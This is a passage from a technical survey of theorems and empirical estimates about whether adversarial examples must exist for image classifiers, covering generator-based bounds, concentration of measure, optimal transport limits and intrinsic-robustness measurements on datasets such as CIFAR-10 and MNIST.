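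Calculating the upper bound in image space requires an estimate of the generator's smoothness. A worst-case ω would have to cover the most extreme codes, so the estimate uses an ω that holds for most codes, and the exceptions are subtracted from the guarantee. For example, half of the codes are within 0.363 of another class. If moving a code that far changes the image by no more than some amount for 75% of codes, then at least 25% of codes meet both conditions, and their images have a robustness of at most that amount.

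The table gives the 25th percentile of each kind of robustness. Latent values are fractions of a typical code's length, and the others are fractions of a typical image's length.

| Data and classifier | Error rate | Latent | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: ceiling | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SVHN: LeNet, 2 layers | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN: ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
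| SVHN: ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10: ceiling | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

In latent space, the upper bound is about 2.5 times the measured robustness on SVHN and four to six times on CIFAR-10. The isoperimetric inequality is the only source of looseness there, so the bound is a fairly realistic limit. The gap is much wider in image space, where the bound is about 12 times the best in-distribution robustness on both datasets and 50 times the adversarially trained network's unconstrained robustness.

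The upper bounds are also too high to show that imperceptible perturbations must exist. If an image's pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, a change of 10% of the image's length is about 13/255 per pixel, and a change of 36% is about 46/255. Both would normally be visible. Ordinary networks change their answers at 0.02% of an image's length, so this weakness must come mostly from the networks and their training. This suggests that there was a great deal of room to improve their robustness.

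Adversarial training brought the Wide ResNet somewhat closer to the bound. It raised the network's unconstrained robustness tenfold but its in-distribution robustness by only 40%, so most of the gain was against images that the generator does not produce. Fawzi and colleagues also noticed that on SVHN the ratio of in-distribution to unconstrained robustness fell towards 2, the figure in Theorem 2, as the networks became more complex. The CIFAR-10 results do not fit this pattern. The ratio was 21 for VGG and about 30 for the standard Wide ResNet, and adversarial training reduced the latter to 4 without changing the network's design.

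The ceilings are estimates. The smoothness calculation ran a gradient search for the largest change around each of 100 random codes. If the search missed the largest change, the true ceiling is higher. However, the smoothness assumption treats every direction as if it were the most sensitive one, which may make the ceiling too high. Later estimates with other methods and generators give a better idea of the range.

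### When the label ought to change

The most serious objection to the theorem is that it counts every changed prediction, even when the change is correct, so its limit also applies to a perfect classifier. For example, a small alteration to an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 should change its label.

The conference reviewer of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this with a generator of faces. Mixing the codes for two real people gives a plausible face that belongs to neither, and a classifier can reasonably assign it to either. The reviewer argued that the theorem depends on there being many such images, so it may have nothing to do with the weakness of neural networks, which researchers test on real pictures. Fawzi and colleagues replied that existing generators produce images from the training distribution. The reviewer was not convinced but still considered the paper a significant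 contribution.

The face example should divide the sum of two random codes by √2 instead of 2. With d = 100, dividing by 2 gives a code with a length of about 7 instead of the usual 10, and fewer than one random code in 100,000 is that short. Dividing by √2 gives an ordinary Gaussian code, so in-between faces are as common as the reviewer claimed.

The isoperimetric inequality itself supports the objection. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) used it to prove that a smooth generator covering two separate groups of images must also produce images in the gap between them. If the groups are equally common and a distance D apart, the fraction of generated images that fall in the gap is at least 2Φ(D/2L) − 1, which is 38% when D = L.

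For two equal classes, Theorem 1 gives exactly the same figure for the share of images within D/2 of a label change, so the images in the gap can make up that entire share. With a classifier's boundary in the middle of the gap, every realistic image could be at least D/2 from a label change, and the theorem would still hold.

A generator can avoid the gap only by becoming less smooth, which weakens the limit. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how large L must be if the data come from two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation s:

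$$L \ge s\, \exp\left(\frac{D^2}{8s^2}\right)$$

where D is now the distance between the cluster centres. For s = 1 and D = 6, L must be at least 90. Theorem 1 then guarantees a change of label for a quarter of the images only within 0.319 × 90, or about 29, which is nearly five times the distance between the clusters. A limit that high is useless. Salmona and colleagues also found that diffusion models seem to fit separate clusters well while the network that guides their steps stays relatively smooth. The complete mapping from noise to image consists of many such steps and can still stretch distances enormously.

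A proof about mistakes must start from the images that a classifier gets wrong. If 1% of codes lead to errors, the isoperimetric inequality implies that half of all codes lie within 2.33 of one that does. But this argument depends on the classifier's error rate and gives no bound for a perfect classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates results that depend on the error rate from those that follow from the geometry of the problem alone. The same choice between the two kinds of result arises in related proofs for data on spheres and cubes. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats concentration of measure as a warning about geometry that probably cannot explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The gap between the upper bounds and the measured values also suggests this.

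### What the limit implies about human vision

The theorem covers every classifier, including people. If a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space produced natural images, small perturbations would change human judgements of most of them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images. They suggest that better models should have fewer latent dimensions or allow abrupt changes, for instance by using a separate generator for each class.

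Their experiments do not establish this conclusion, because with d = 100 the upper bounds of 10% and 36% are high enough to be compatible with robust human vision. The bounds would contradict human robustness only if the much larger latent spaces needed for more complex images lowered them to the size of changes that people ignore.

The premise about human vision is also less secure than it seems. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. Each image contained 150,528 colour values, and the ℓ2 budget was 30, or about 0.08 per value. Perturbations designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed on an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from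 the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

For an image whose colour values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, a change of this size is about 15% of the image's length, which falls between the two ceilings. The datasets and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but human judgement can evidently change at distances of this order. People may also have been right to change their answers, because the perturbation can add visible features of another animal.

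Evidence from single neurons suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) reports that neurons in a visual area of the primate brain respond strongly to small, carefully chosen perturbations. Primate vision may be less robust than researchers have assumed. Alternatively, the brain may combine the responses of many sensitive neurons into a stable judgement, and the premise could then still hold for perturbations much smaller than those Gaziv and colleagues used.

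## Other proofs that adversarial examples must exist, and the assumptions they need

The limit for Gaussian generators counts every change of label, including correct ones. Other proofs start from a classifier's mistakes, or make assumptions about the images instead of a latent space. Each proof covers only certain kinds of data, which may not include photographs.

### Mistakes on a high-dimensional sphere

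Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point is on. Measuring the point's distance from the centre always gives the right answer.

Suppose a trained classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong in m = 500 dimensions. An isoperimetric inequality for the sphere shows that the mistakes are as far as possible from the other points if they form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. The distances in this most favourable case are easy to estimate:

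1. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045.
2. A cap that contains 1% of the points therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, at a height of 0.104.
3. Half of all points lie above the equator (height 0), so they are within about 0.10 of a mistake.
4. 99% of points lie above a height of −0.104, so they are within about 0.21 of a mistake.

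Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so these are short distances. For an error rate R, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-R)}{\sqrt m}$$

Doubling the average distance in this example would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

The proof uses the error-region definition of success, and the attacker stays on the same sphere, so the true label cannot change. This avoids the main objection to the theorem for Gaussian generators, but the result applies only to classifiers that make mistakes.

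A network can have adversarial examples close to typical points even when its error rate is too low to measure. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million test points. Their attack still found mistakes on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For an error rate of one in ten million, the largest possible average distance is about 0.23. For networks with an error rate high enough to measure, the distances were close to the theoretical maximum, whatever the network's design.

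A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have mistakes nearby. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than half the coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. The errors in the coefficients average out for a random point, but an attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is outside the range.

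With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that needs only a modest number of examples. In high dimensions, two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking all points that are within slightly more than 1.41 of each other joins the inner points into one group and leaves the outer ones isolated. Robust classification is therefore possible on this data, but any remaining error makes a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations.

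Unlike a sphere, which varies equally in all directions, handwritten digits vary mostly in a few, and mistakes placed at the far end of one of those directions are a long way from most digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covers 1% of MNIST but lies 6.59 away from the digits on average. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its mistakes were only 1.3 away on average, so its error rate does not explain its vulnerability on MNIST.

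### Other concentrated data

The sphere argument needs only concentration of measure, which many other distributions share. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, describe a distribution by its concentration function α(η). To find it, take any set A with a probability of at least ½, widen it by η, and record the probability left outside. The largest such remainder is

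$$\alpha(\eta) = \sup\left\{\,1 - \Pr(x \in A_\eta) \;:\; \Pr(x \in A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\right\}$$

If the classifier's error rate is greater than α(η₁), more than half of all inputs lie within η₁ of a mistake. To see why, suppose instead that at least half of the inputs are further than η₁ from every mistake. Widening this set by η₁ leaves out at most α(η₁) of all inputs, which is less than the error rate, so the widened set must contain a mistake. That mistake would be within η₁ of an input in the original set, which contradicts the assumption. Widening the set of inputs within η₁ of a mistake by a further η₂ then shows that at least 1 − α(η₂) of all inputs lie within η₁ + η₂ of a mistake.

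This argument doesn't require knowing which shape is the most favourable, but its limits are slightly looser. For the sphere with 1% error, it shows that half of the points are within 0.13 of a mistake and 99% are within 0.26, compared with 0.10 and 0.21 above.

It also covers inputs made of m independent features, with distance measured by the number of features changed. With 10,000 features and a 1% error rate, changing about 230 features is enough to cause a mistake on half of the inputs, and about 300 is enough for 99%. The number of changes needed grows only like √m, so it becomes a smaller share of the features as m increases. Diochnos and colleagues had already proved the special case of random bits, which *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) discusses.

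Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same inequality to training data. Suppose a learning method misclassifies a particular test image for 1% of all possible training sets of 10,000 examples. An attacker who replaces about 300 examples with other correctly labelled ones can then cause this mistake for 99% of training sets.

These proofs do not provide a practical way to find the perturbations, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time. Independence is the harder condition to meet, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related.

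Dohmatob (2018), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, starts from a transport inequality instead. Let μ be the distribution of one class. The assumption is that every other distribution ν satisfies

$$W_2(\nu,\mu) \le s\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}$$

where W₂ is the root-mean-square distance between the two distributions when their points are paired in the best way. A Gaussian class with standard deviation s in every direction satisfies this inequality. If R is the error rate on the class, the share A of inputs that lie further than η from any mistake is at most

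$$A \le \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\eta}{s} - \sqrt{2\ln(1/R)}\right)^2\right)$$

once η/s is larger than the square root. To see why, restrict the class first to its mistakes and then to the inputs that survive the attack. These restrictions have KL divergences of ln(1/R) and ln(1/A) from the full class, so the assumption limits how far each can be from it. The two restricted distributions must also be at least η apart, because no survivor is within η of a mistake. Adding the two limits gives η ≤ s√(2 ln(1/R)) + s√(2 ln(1/A)), which rearranges to the bound.

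For a 1% error rate and η = 5s, at most 14.5% of the inputs survive perturbations of that size. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality lowers this bound to 0.4%, but it applies to far fewer distributions. A perturbation of 5s is small in high dimensions. For images with 3,072 values, it is about 9% of a typical image's distance from the class mean.

### Classes spread over many images

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) assume that each class is spread out, meaning that its probability density never exceeds some limit. They do not require the classifier to make mistakes. Their simplest theorem concerns points on a sphere, and a second covers images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which lie in an m-dimensional cube.

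Let U be the highest density of a class on the cube, where U = 1 means that the class covers the whole cube evenly. Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance η of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\eta^2}}{2\pi\eta}$$

The paper prints 2π instead of π in the exponent, an error that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects. The proof widens the part of the cube outside the class's region. By an isoperimetric inequality, the widened set leaves very little of the cube's volume uncovered, and a class with bounded density cannot put much of its probability in that small volume.

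For U = 1 and η = 1, the guarantee is 99.3%. This perturbation changes each value by about 4.6/255 on average in an image with 3,072 values, and by 0.7/255 in one with 150,528. If U stayed bounded as images grew, almost every image would therefore have an imperceptible adversarial perturbation.

The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. Like the theorem for Gaussian generators, it counts attacks that turn an image into a member of another class.

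The strength of the guarantee also depends on the norm. The cube bound is no better for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2 at the same value of η. For a class with U = 1 that the classifier assigns to half of the cube, even the sharper version of the bound guarantees success on only 53% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 50% are misclassified without any attack. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match the bound, so a better proof would not strengthen it much. The guarantee is stronger for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. With U = 1, changing 65 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST-sized image is enough to succeed on 99% of a class.

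*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* extends the ℓ2 theorem to targeted attacks. If the classifier assigns at least a fraction V of the cube to the target class, the attacker needs an extra distance of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π), which is 0.86 for V = 0.1. This extra distance does not grow with m, so it matters less in larger images.

### When more pixels make no difference

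The density limit U is the weak point of the cube theorem. If a class evenly fills a smaller cube, with sides of 0.9 instead of 1, its density is (1/0.9)^m, which exceeds 10¹⁴⁰ for m = 3,072 values. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless the perturbation averages at least about 0.18 per value, or 46/255. Adding pixels does not help, because the density grows as fast as the exponential term shrinks.

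Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that the limit on ℓ2 robustness grows by a factor of exactly b, as does the length of the image. Neither size can be fundamentally harder to defend, because a classifier for large digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small digits, and a classifier for small digits can enlarge its input and use a classifier for large ones.

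Ordinary networks were nevertheless more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which must result from how they learned. After adversarial training, the networks behaved as predicted, and the perturbations needed to fool them doubled each time the width of the digits doubled.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than those trained on digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, although the two kinds of image have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely and lowers U. This explanation is plausible, but tests on trained networks cannot show whether the photographs lower the limit on achievable robustness or just make robust classification harder to learn.

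### The lowest possible error for two known classes

If the distributions of two classes are known, optimal transport gives an exact limit without assuming concentration or a bounded density. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived it for an attacker with budget ε. For equally common classes, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack is

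$$R_{\min}(\varepsilon) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \min_{\text{pairings}} \Pr\big(\|x_+ - x_-\| > 2\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

Each pairing matches the points of one class, x₊, with those of the other, x₋. If two paired points are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. The classifier has to give that point a single label, so under the corrupted-instance definition it gets at least one of the pair wrong. Half the share of pairs this close is therefore a lower bound on the error, and the theorem shows that the best pairing gives the exact value.

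If two Gaussian classes have standard deviation σ in every direction and means at −2σ and +2σ along one axis, the best classifier divides them halfway between the means. An attacker with budget ε can move each point ε closer to the boundary, so the lowest possible error under attack is Φ(−(2σ − ε)/σ) for budgets up to 2σ.

| ℓ2 budget | Pairs the attacker can merge | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
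| 0 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.5σ | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| σ | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| 1.5σ | 61.7% | 30.9% |
| 2σ | 100% | 50% |

At a budget of 2σ, no classifier can do better than guessing. The number of dimensions does not enter the calculation, so adding a thousand coordinates that are the same for both classes would not change the result. The distance between the classes matters much more. If the means were at ±20σ, the lowest possible error would be about 0.1% even at a budget of 17σ. The classes would be just as concentrated as before, but a good classifier would make almost no mistakes for an attacker to exploit.

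For real photographs, nobody knows the full distributions, so researchers have to estimate such limits from samples.

### Images confined to a small part of the space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) worked out what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist, in a result that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* describes. At least one class must be localised. This means that nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions:

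$$\Pr(x \in S) \ge 1 - b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-am}$$

Here b is a small share of the class that may fall outside the region S, C is a constant, and a is the rate of shrinkage, which must be faster for a larger perturbation budget. Localisation is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, because two tiny regions can still lie next to each other. If the regions for different classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

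*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested whether natural images are localised. Its three collections contain photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by the model that made them. For each class, the researchers found the directions in which the images vary and measured the smallest box along those directions that holds all of the images. They then calculated

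$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{m}$$

A cube of the same volume has sides of length e^(−λ), compared with 1 for the full space of images. The table gives the side lengths for the reported averages.

| Images | One class, 32 × 32 pixels | Whole collection, 32 × 32 | One class, 96 × 96 pixels | Whole collection, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
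| AI-generated | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The classes are strongly localised, and more so at higher resolution, so the cube theorem is useless for them. For an average seed class at 32 × 32 pixels, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when the perturbation averages about half of the full brightness range per value, which is usually a larger change than replacing the image with plain grey. Successful attacks in the study typically needed only 0.001 to 0.01 of that range.

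The measured volumes are rough. The method needs more images than there are values in each image, and a 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 values. The researchers had only 300 photographs of each kind of seed, so they flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed them to make at least 30,000 images per class. These variants may miss much of the variety in new photographs, which would make the box too small. The box also includes corners that no image occupies, which makes it too large.

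The table shows that most of the localisation is common to the whole collection. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in any picture, especially at high resolution, and this alone shrinks the volume. This similarity does little to separate one class from another, and the researchers consider that separation generally intractable to measure for real images.

Some theorems still apply to localised images. The spheres in the example by Gilmer and colleagues have no volume in the surrounding space, yet a small error rate still puts mistakes close to almost every point on them. The images from a smooth generator with 100 latent dimensions also have no volume in the space of all possible images, and the limit for Gaussian generators still applies to them. Both results depend on how the data are spread within their own small region, which their volume in the box does not measure.

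### Why attacks become easier at higher resolution

In the same study, larger images were easier to attack, the opposite of what we would expect if localisation alone protected classifiers. The study trained 192 networks on versions of the images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, using four architectures, three defences and an undefended baseline. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed for a 90% attack success rate fell from the smallest to the largest images by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. For seeds, the root-mean-square change fell from about 6.6/255 to 1.7/255 per value.

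The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this. The averaging argument that Shafahi and colleagues used for enlarged digits suggests that the networks are the main cause. Averaging blocks of pixels cannot increase the root-mean-square size of a perturbation. A robust classifier for small images would therefore be at least as robust per pixel on large images that are first averaged down, although it would lose any accuracy that depends on fine detail. Higher resolution thus does not force robustness down at a given level of accuracy, and training evidently did not produce such a classifier.

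### Random networks

Networks can be vulnerable whatever the data look like. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. The input is fixed, and the weights are random, as they are before training. Suppose each position in the input holds C numbers, called channels, and that C is even. Suppose also that each activation function σ is odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), and that the sign of the output gives the class. With a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−t²/32) over the choice of weights, either the output is exactly zero or a perturbation no longer than

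$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{C-2}}$$

times the length of the input changes the predicted class. For typical inputs with many positions, the bound is smaller still.

The proof rotates the channels at every position in the same way. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of the random weights, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a new first layer. A fixed input to a random network therefore behaves like a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. With odd activations, negating the input negates the output, so half of the rotations fall in each class. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then shows that almost every rotation is close to rotations in both classes.

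A 95% probability requires t ≈ 10.9. A fully connected network treats the whole image as one position, so for an image with 150,528 values the perturbation is at most 2.8% of the image's length. For 784 values the limit is 39%, and a perturbation that large is easy to see. The guarantee is also useless for a convolutional network applied to ordinary photographs, because each position has only three colour channels.

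Daniely proves a similar but weaker result for networks with ReLU activations and a fixed number of layers. Neither proof includes a method for finding the perturbation, although earlier work on fully connected random networks showed that gradient descent can find one. The theorem shows that networks can be vulnerable before training, even on tasks for which a robust classifier exists. Training changes the weights, so the theorem does not establish that a trained network must be vulnerable.

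## Estimating the maximum robustness on image datasets

Most of these proofs depend on a property of the data distribution, such as how concentrated it is, that nobody can calculate exactly for photographs. Researchers have therefore used image datasets to estimate intrinsic robustness, the best robustness that any classifier in a stated class can reach on a given data distribution. The most common test uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Estimates of the maximum robustness on this test range from about 71% to 94% of images, depending on the method and the error rate it assumes.

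### Searching for the least expanding set of mistakes

A classifier with error rate R gets some set A of images wrong. Under the error-region definition, an attacker with budget ε succeeds on every image within ε of that set. The most robust classifier is therefore the one whose mistakes form the set that grows least when widened by ε, and the ceiling is

$$1 - \min_{A:\;\Pr(x \in A)\, \ge\, R} \Pr(x \in A_\varepsilon)$$

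*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated this minimum from samples. It replaced each probability with a share of the sampled images and searched only sets with simple shapes: everything outside T boxes for ℓ∞, and unions of T balls for ℓ2. Very flexible shapes would let the search pick out 5% of the training images while avoiding their neighbours by luck, and the result would not hold for new images, as happened with sets defined by a neural network. The paper proved that the estimate for boxes or balls converges to the true value if T keeps growing and the number of images grows at least as fast as T⁴.

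Finding the best boxes exactly is too hard, so they used an approximate search:

1. Rank the images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded regions come first.
2. Group the most crowded images into T clusters and draw a box around each.
3. Extend every box by ε on all sides. The images outside the extended boxes are the mistakes, and the images outside the original boxes are those an attacker can turn into mistakes.
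4. Adjust the number of images in step 2 until the mistakes make up the required share R.

On CIFAR-10, the search found a set that contains 5.9% of the test images, or 18.1% when widened by 8/255. A classifier that was wrong only on this set would have 81.9% accuracy under attack.

For a fair comparison with an adversarially trained network from 2018, Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with that network's error rate of 12.7%. The estimated maximum robustness was 70.8%, and the network reached 47.0%. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the estimated maximum was 91.7% and the network reached 89.3%, which suggested little room for improvement. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST, the estimated maximum was 97.9% and the best classifier reached 80%.

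However, a search for a minimum can miss it. If a better set exists, the true ceiling is higher than the estimate, so these figures are not limits that a classifier could never exceed. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better sets by searching half-spaces. The ℓ∞ distance from an image x to the half-space wᵀx + b ≤ 0 has a simple formula:

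$$\frac{w^\top x + b}{\|w\|_1}$$

for any image outside it, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A good half-space therefore lies along a direction in which images vary a lot but an attacker can't move them far.

Average brightness is one such direction. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.031) can change the average by no more than that. Suppose average brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, and a classifier gets only the darkest 5% of images wrong. Adding the images that the attacker can darken enough to fall in this set increases it to about 8.3%. The search by Prescott and colleagues starts from the main directions of variation in the dataset and finds sets that grow even less.

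| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Assumed error rate | Ceiling with boxes | Ceiling with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 5% | 85.2% | 93.2% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 89.8% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 81.9% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 71.2% | 92.7% |

An estimate of this kind can be wrong because the best set has a different shape from those searched, because the sample is unrepresentative, or because the search misses the best set of the chosen shape. The SVHN boxes show the effect of sampling, since the set of mistakes covered 5.2% of the training images but 8.8% of the test images. The box method's overall error was large in a test on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions. The least expanding set there with a probability of 5% grows to 25.9% when widened by one standard deviation. The half-space search found a set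 that grew to 26.4%, while the best set from the box search grew to 89.8%.

The half-space results overturn the earlier conclusion about MNIST. The 2018 network had an error rate of 1.2%, close to the 1% assumed in the table, so its robustness of 89.3% was well below the limit set by concentration. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with a 5% error rate can't exceed 95% accuracy even without an attack, and concentration lowers this limit by only about one percentage point. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of adversarial vulnerability on these datasets.

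### Mistakes where people disagree

A classifier that failed only on the darkest images would be very robust, but no known training method would produce it. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, prove that the same problem arises with two Gaussian classes, because the least expanding set of mistakes lies at the far end of one class, where even a simple classifier would be right. Real classifiers are more likely to make mistakes near the boundary between classes.

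They therefore restricted the search to sets of images that people find hard to label. The CIFAR-10H dataset records how many people chose each label for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If s_y(x) is the share of people who chose label y for image x, and c is the official label, the image's label uncertainty is

$$u(x) = 1 - s_c(x) + \max_{y \ne c} s_y(x)$$

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. If 60% of people choose the official label "cat" and 35% choose "dog", the score is 0.75. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. For the leading networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the images they misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23.

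Zhang and Evans required the set of mistakes to have an average score of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an error rate of about 8% and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this requirement lowered the estimated maximum robustness to about 82%, compared with 90% for half-spaces without it. The best network at the time reached 66%.

Some of that drop may come from the new search method, which used only 5,000 images for the search and relied on unions of boxes, which had done much worse than half-spaces in the earlier tests. But its estimates were lower than those from the same kind of search without the label requirement, so the labels do seem to matter. The threshold of 0.17 is based on networks from 2021, however, and a future classifier could make different mistakes.

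### A separate generator for each class

The upper bound by Fawzi and colleagues relies on a single generator for all classes, and the gaps between classes raise the generator's Lipschitz constant. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) estimates a constant of 27 for an ordinary GAN trained on MNIST. With that value, the bound gives no limit on robustness for ℓ2 budgets below 3.

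They removed this restriction by using a conditional generator, which in effect has a separate function g_i for each class i. None of these functions has to cross a gap, and the estimated constants for the digits 0 to 4 fell to between 8 and 10. But moving a code within one class's latent space no longer leads to another class, so the proof can't rely on a correct change of label. It starts from the classifier's mistakes instead. If class i makes up a share p_i of the images and the classifier has error rate R_i on it, the isoperimetric inequality gives

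$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(R_i) + \frac{\varepsilon}{L_i}\right) - \kappa$$

Here L_i limits how much g_i stretches distances around a typical code, and κ is a small allowance for codes where it stretches them more. With an error rate of 5% in every class, ε/L_i = 1 and κ close to 0, the attack succeeds on at least 26% of images. The bound uses the error-region definition of success, so it avoids the objection that the perturbed image's label ought to change.

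The researchers tested the bound on generated MNIST digits and on "ImageNet10", a set of generated pictures, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, from ten ImageNet classes. They assumed error rates of 1.5% for the digits and 15% for ImageNet10, based on the best classifiers they trained on the same data.

| Generated data | ℓ2 budget | Estimated ceiling | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
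| MNIST | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet10 | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

These ceilings are probably too low, because they rise with L_i and the method used to estimate L_i tends to underestimate it. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,000 random codes near each starting code and recorded the largest stretch, but random moves rarely follow the most sensitive direction. If all the stretching happened along one direction in a 120-dimensional latent space, the best of 2,000 random directions would typically show only about a third of it.

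The reported figures also fit the formula only if every class has the same error rate. A classifier with an overall error rate of 15% could misclassify every image in one of the ten classes and half the images in another. The first class would have no correct answers left to attack, and the ceiling at a budget of 2 would be about 85% instead of 82%.

The researchers also estimated a lower limit on the ceiling. Any classifier could in principle be changed to give the right answer for every image that the generator can't produce, which would make its robustness equal to its in-distribution robustness. The true ceiling must therefore be at least as high as the in-distribution robustness of any classifier with the assumed error rate. For the adversarially trained networks, in-distribution robustness was much higher than unconstrained robustness and closer to the estimated ceiling, especially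 on ImageNet10. But these values come from a difficult search in latent space, and any attack that the search missed would make them too high.

None of this measures how well the generated pictures represent real ones. It is fair to compare the estimated maximum robustness with the classifier's robustness because both figures come from generated pictures, but neither applies directly to photographs.

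### Pairing up the training images

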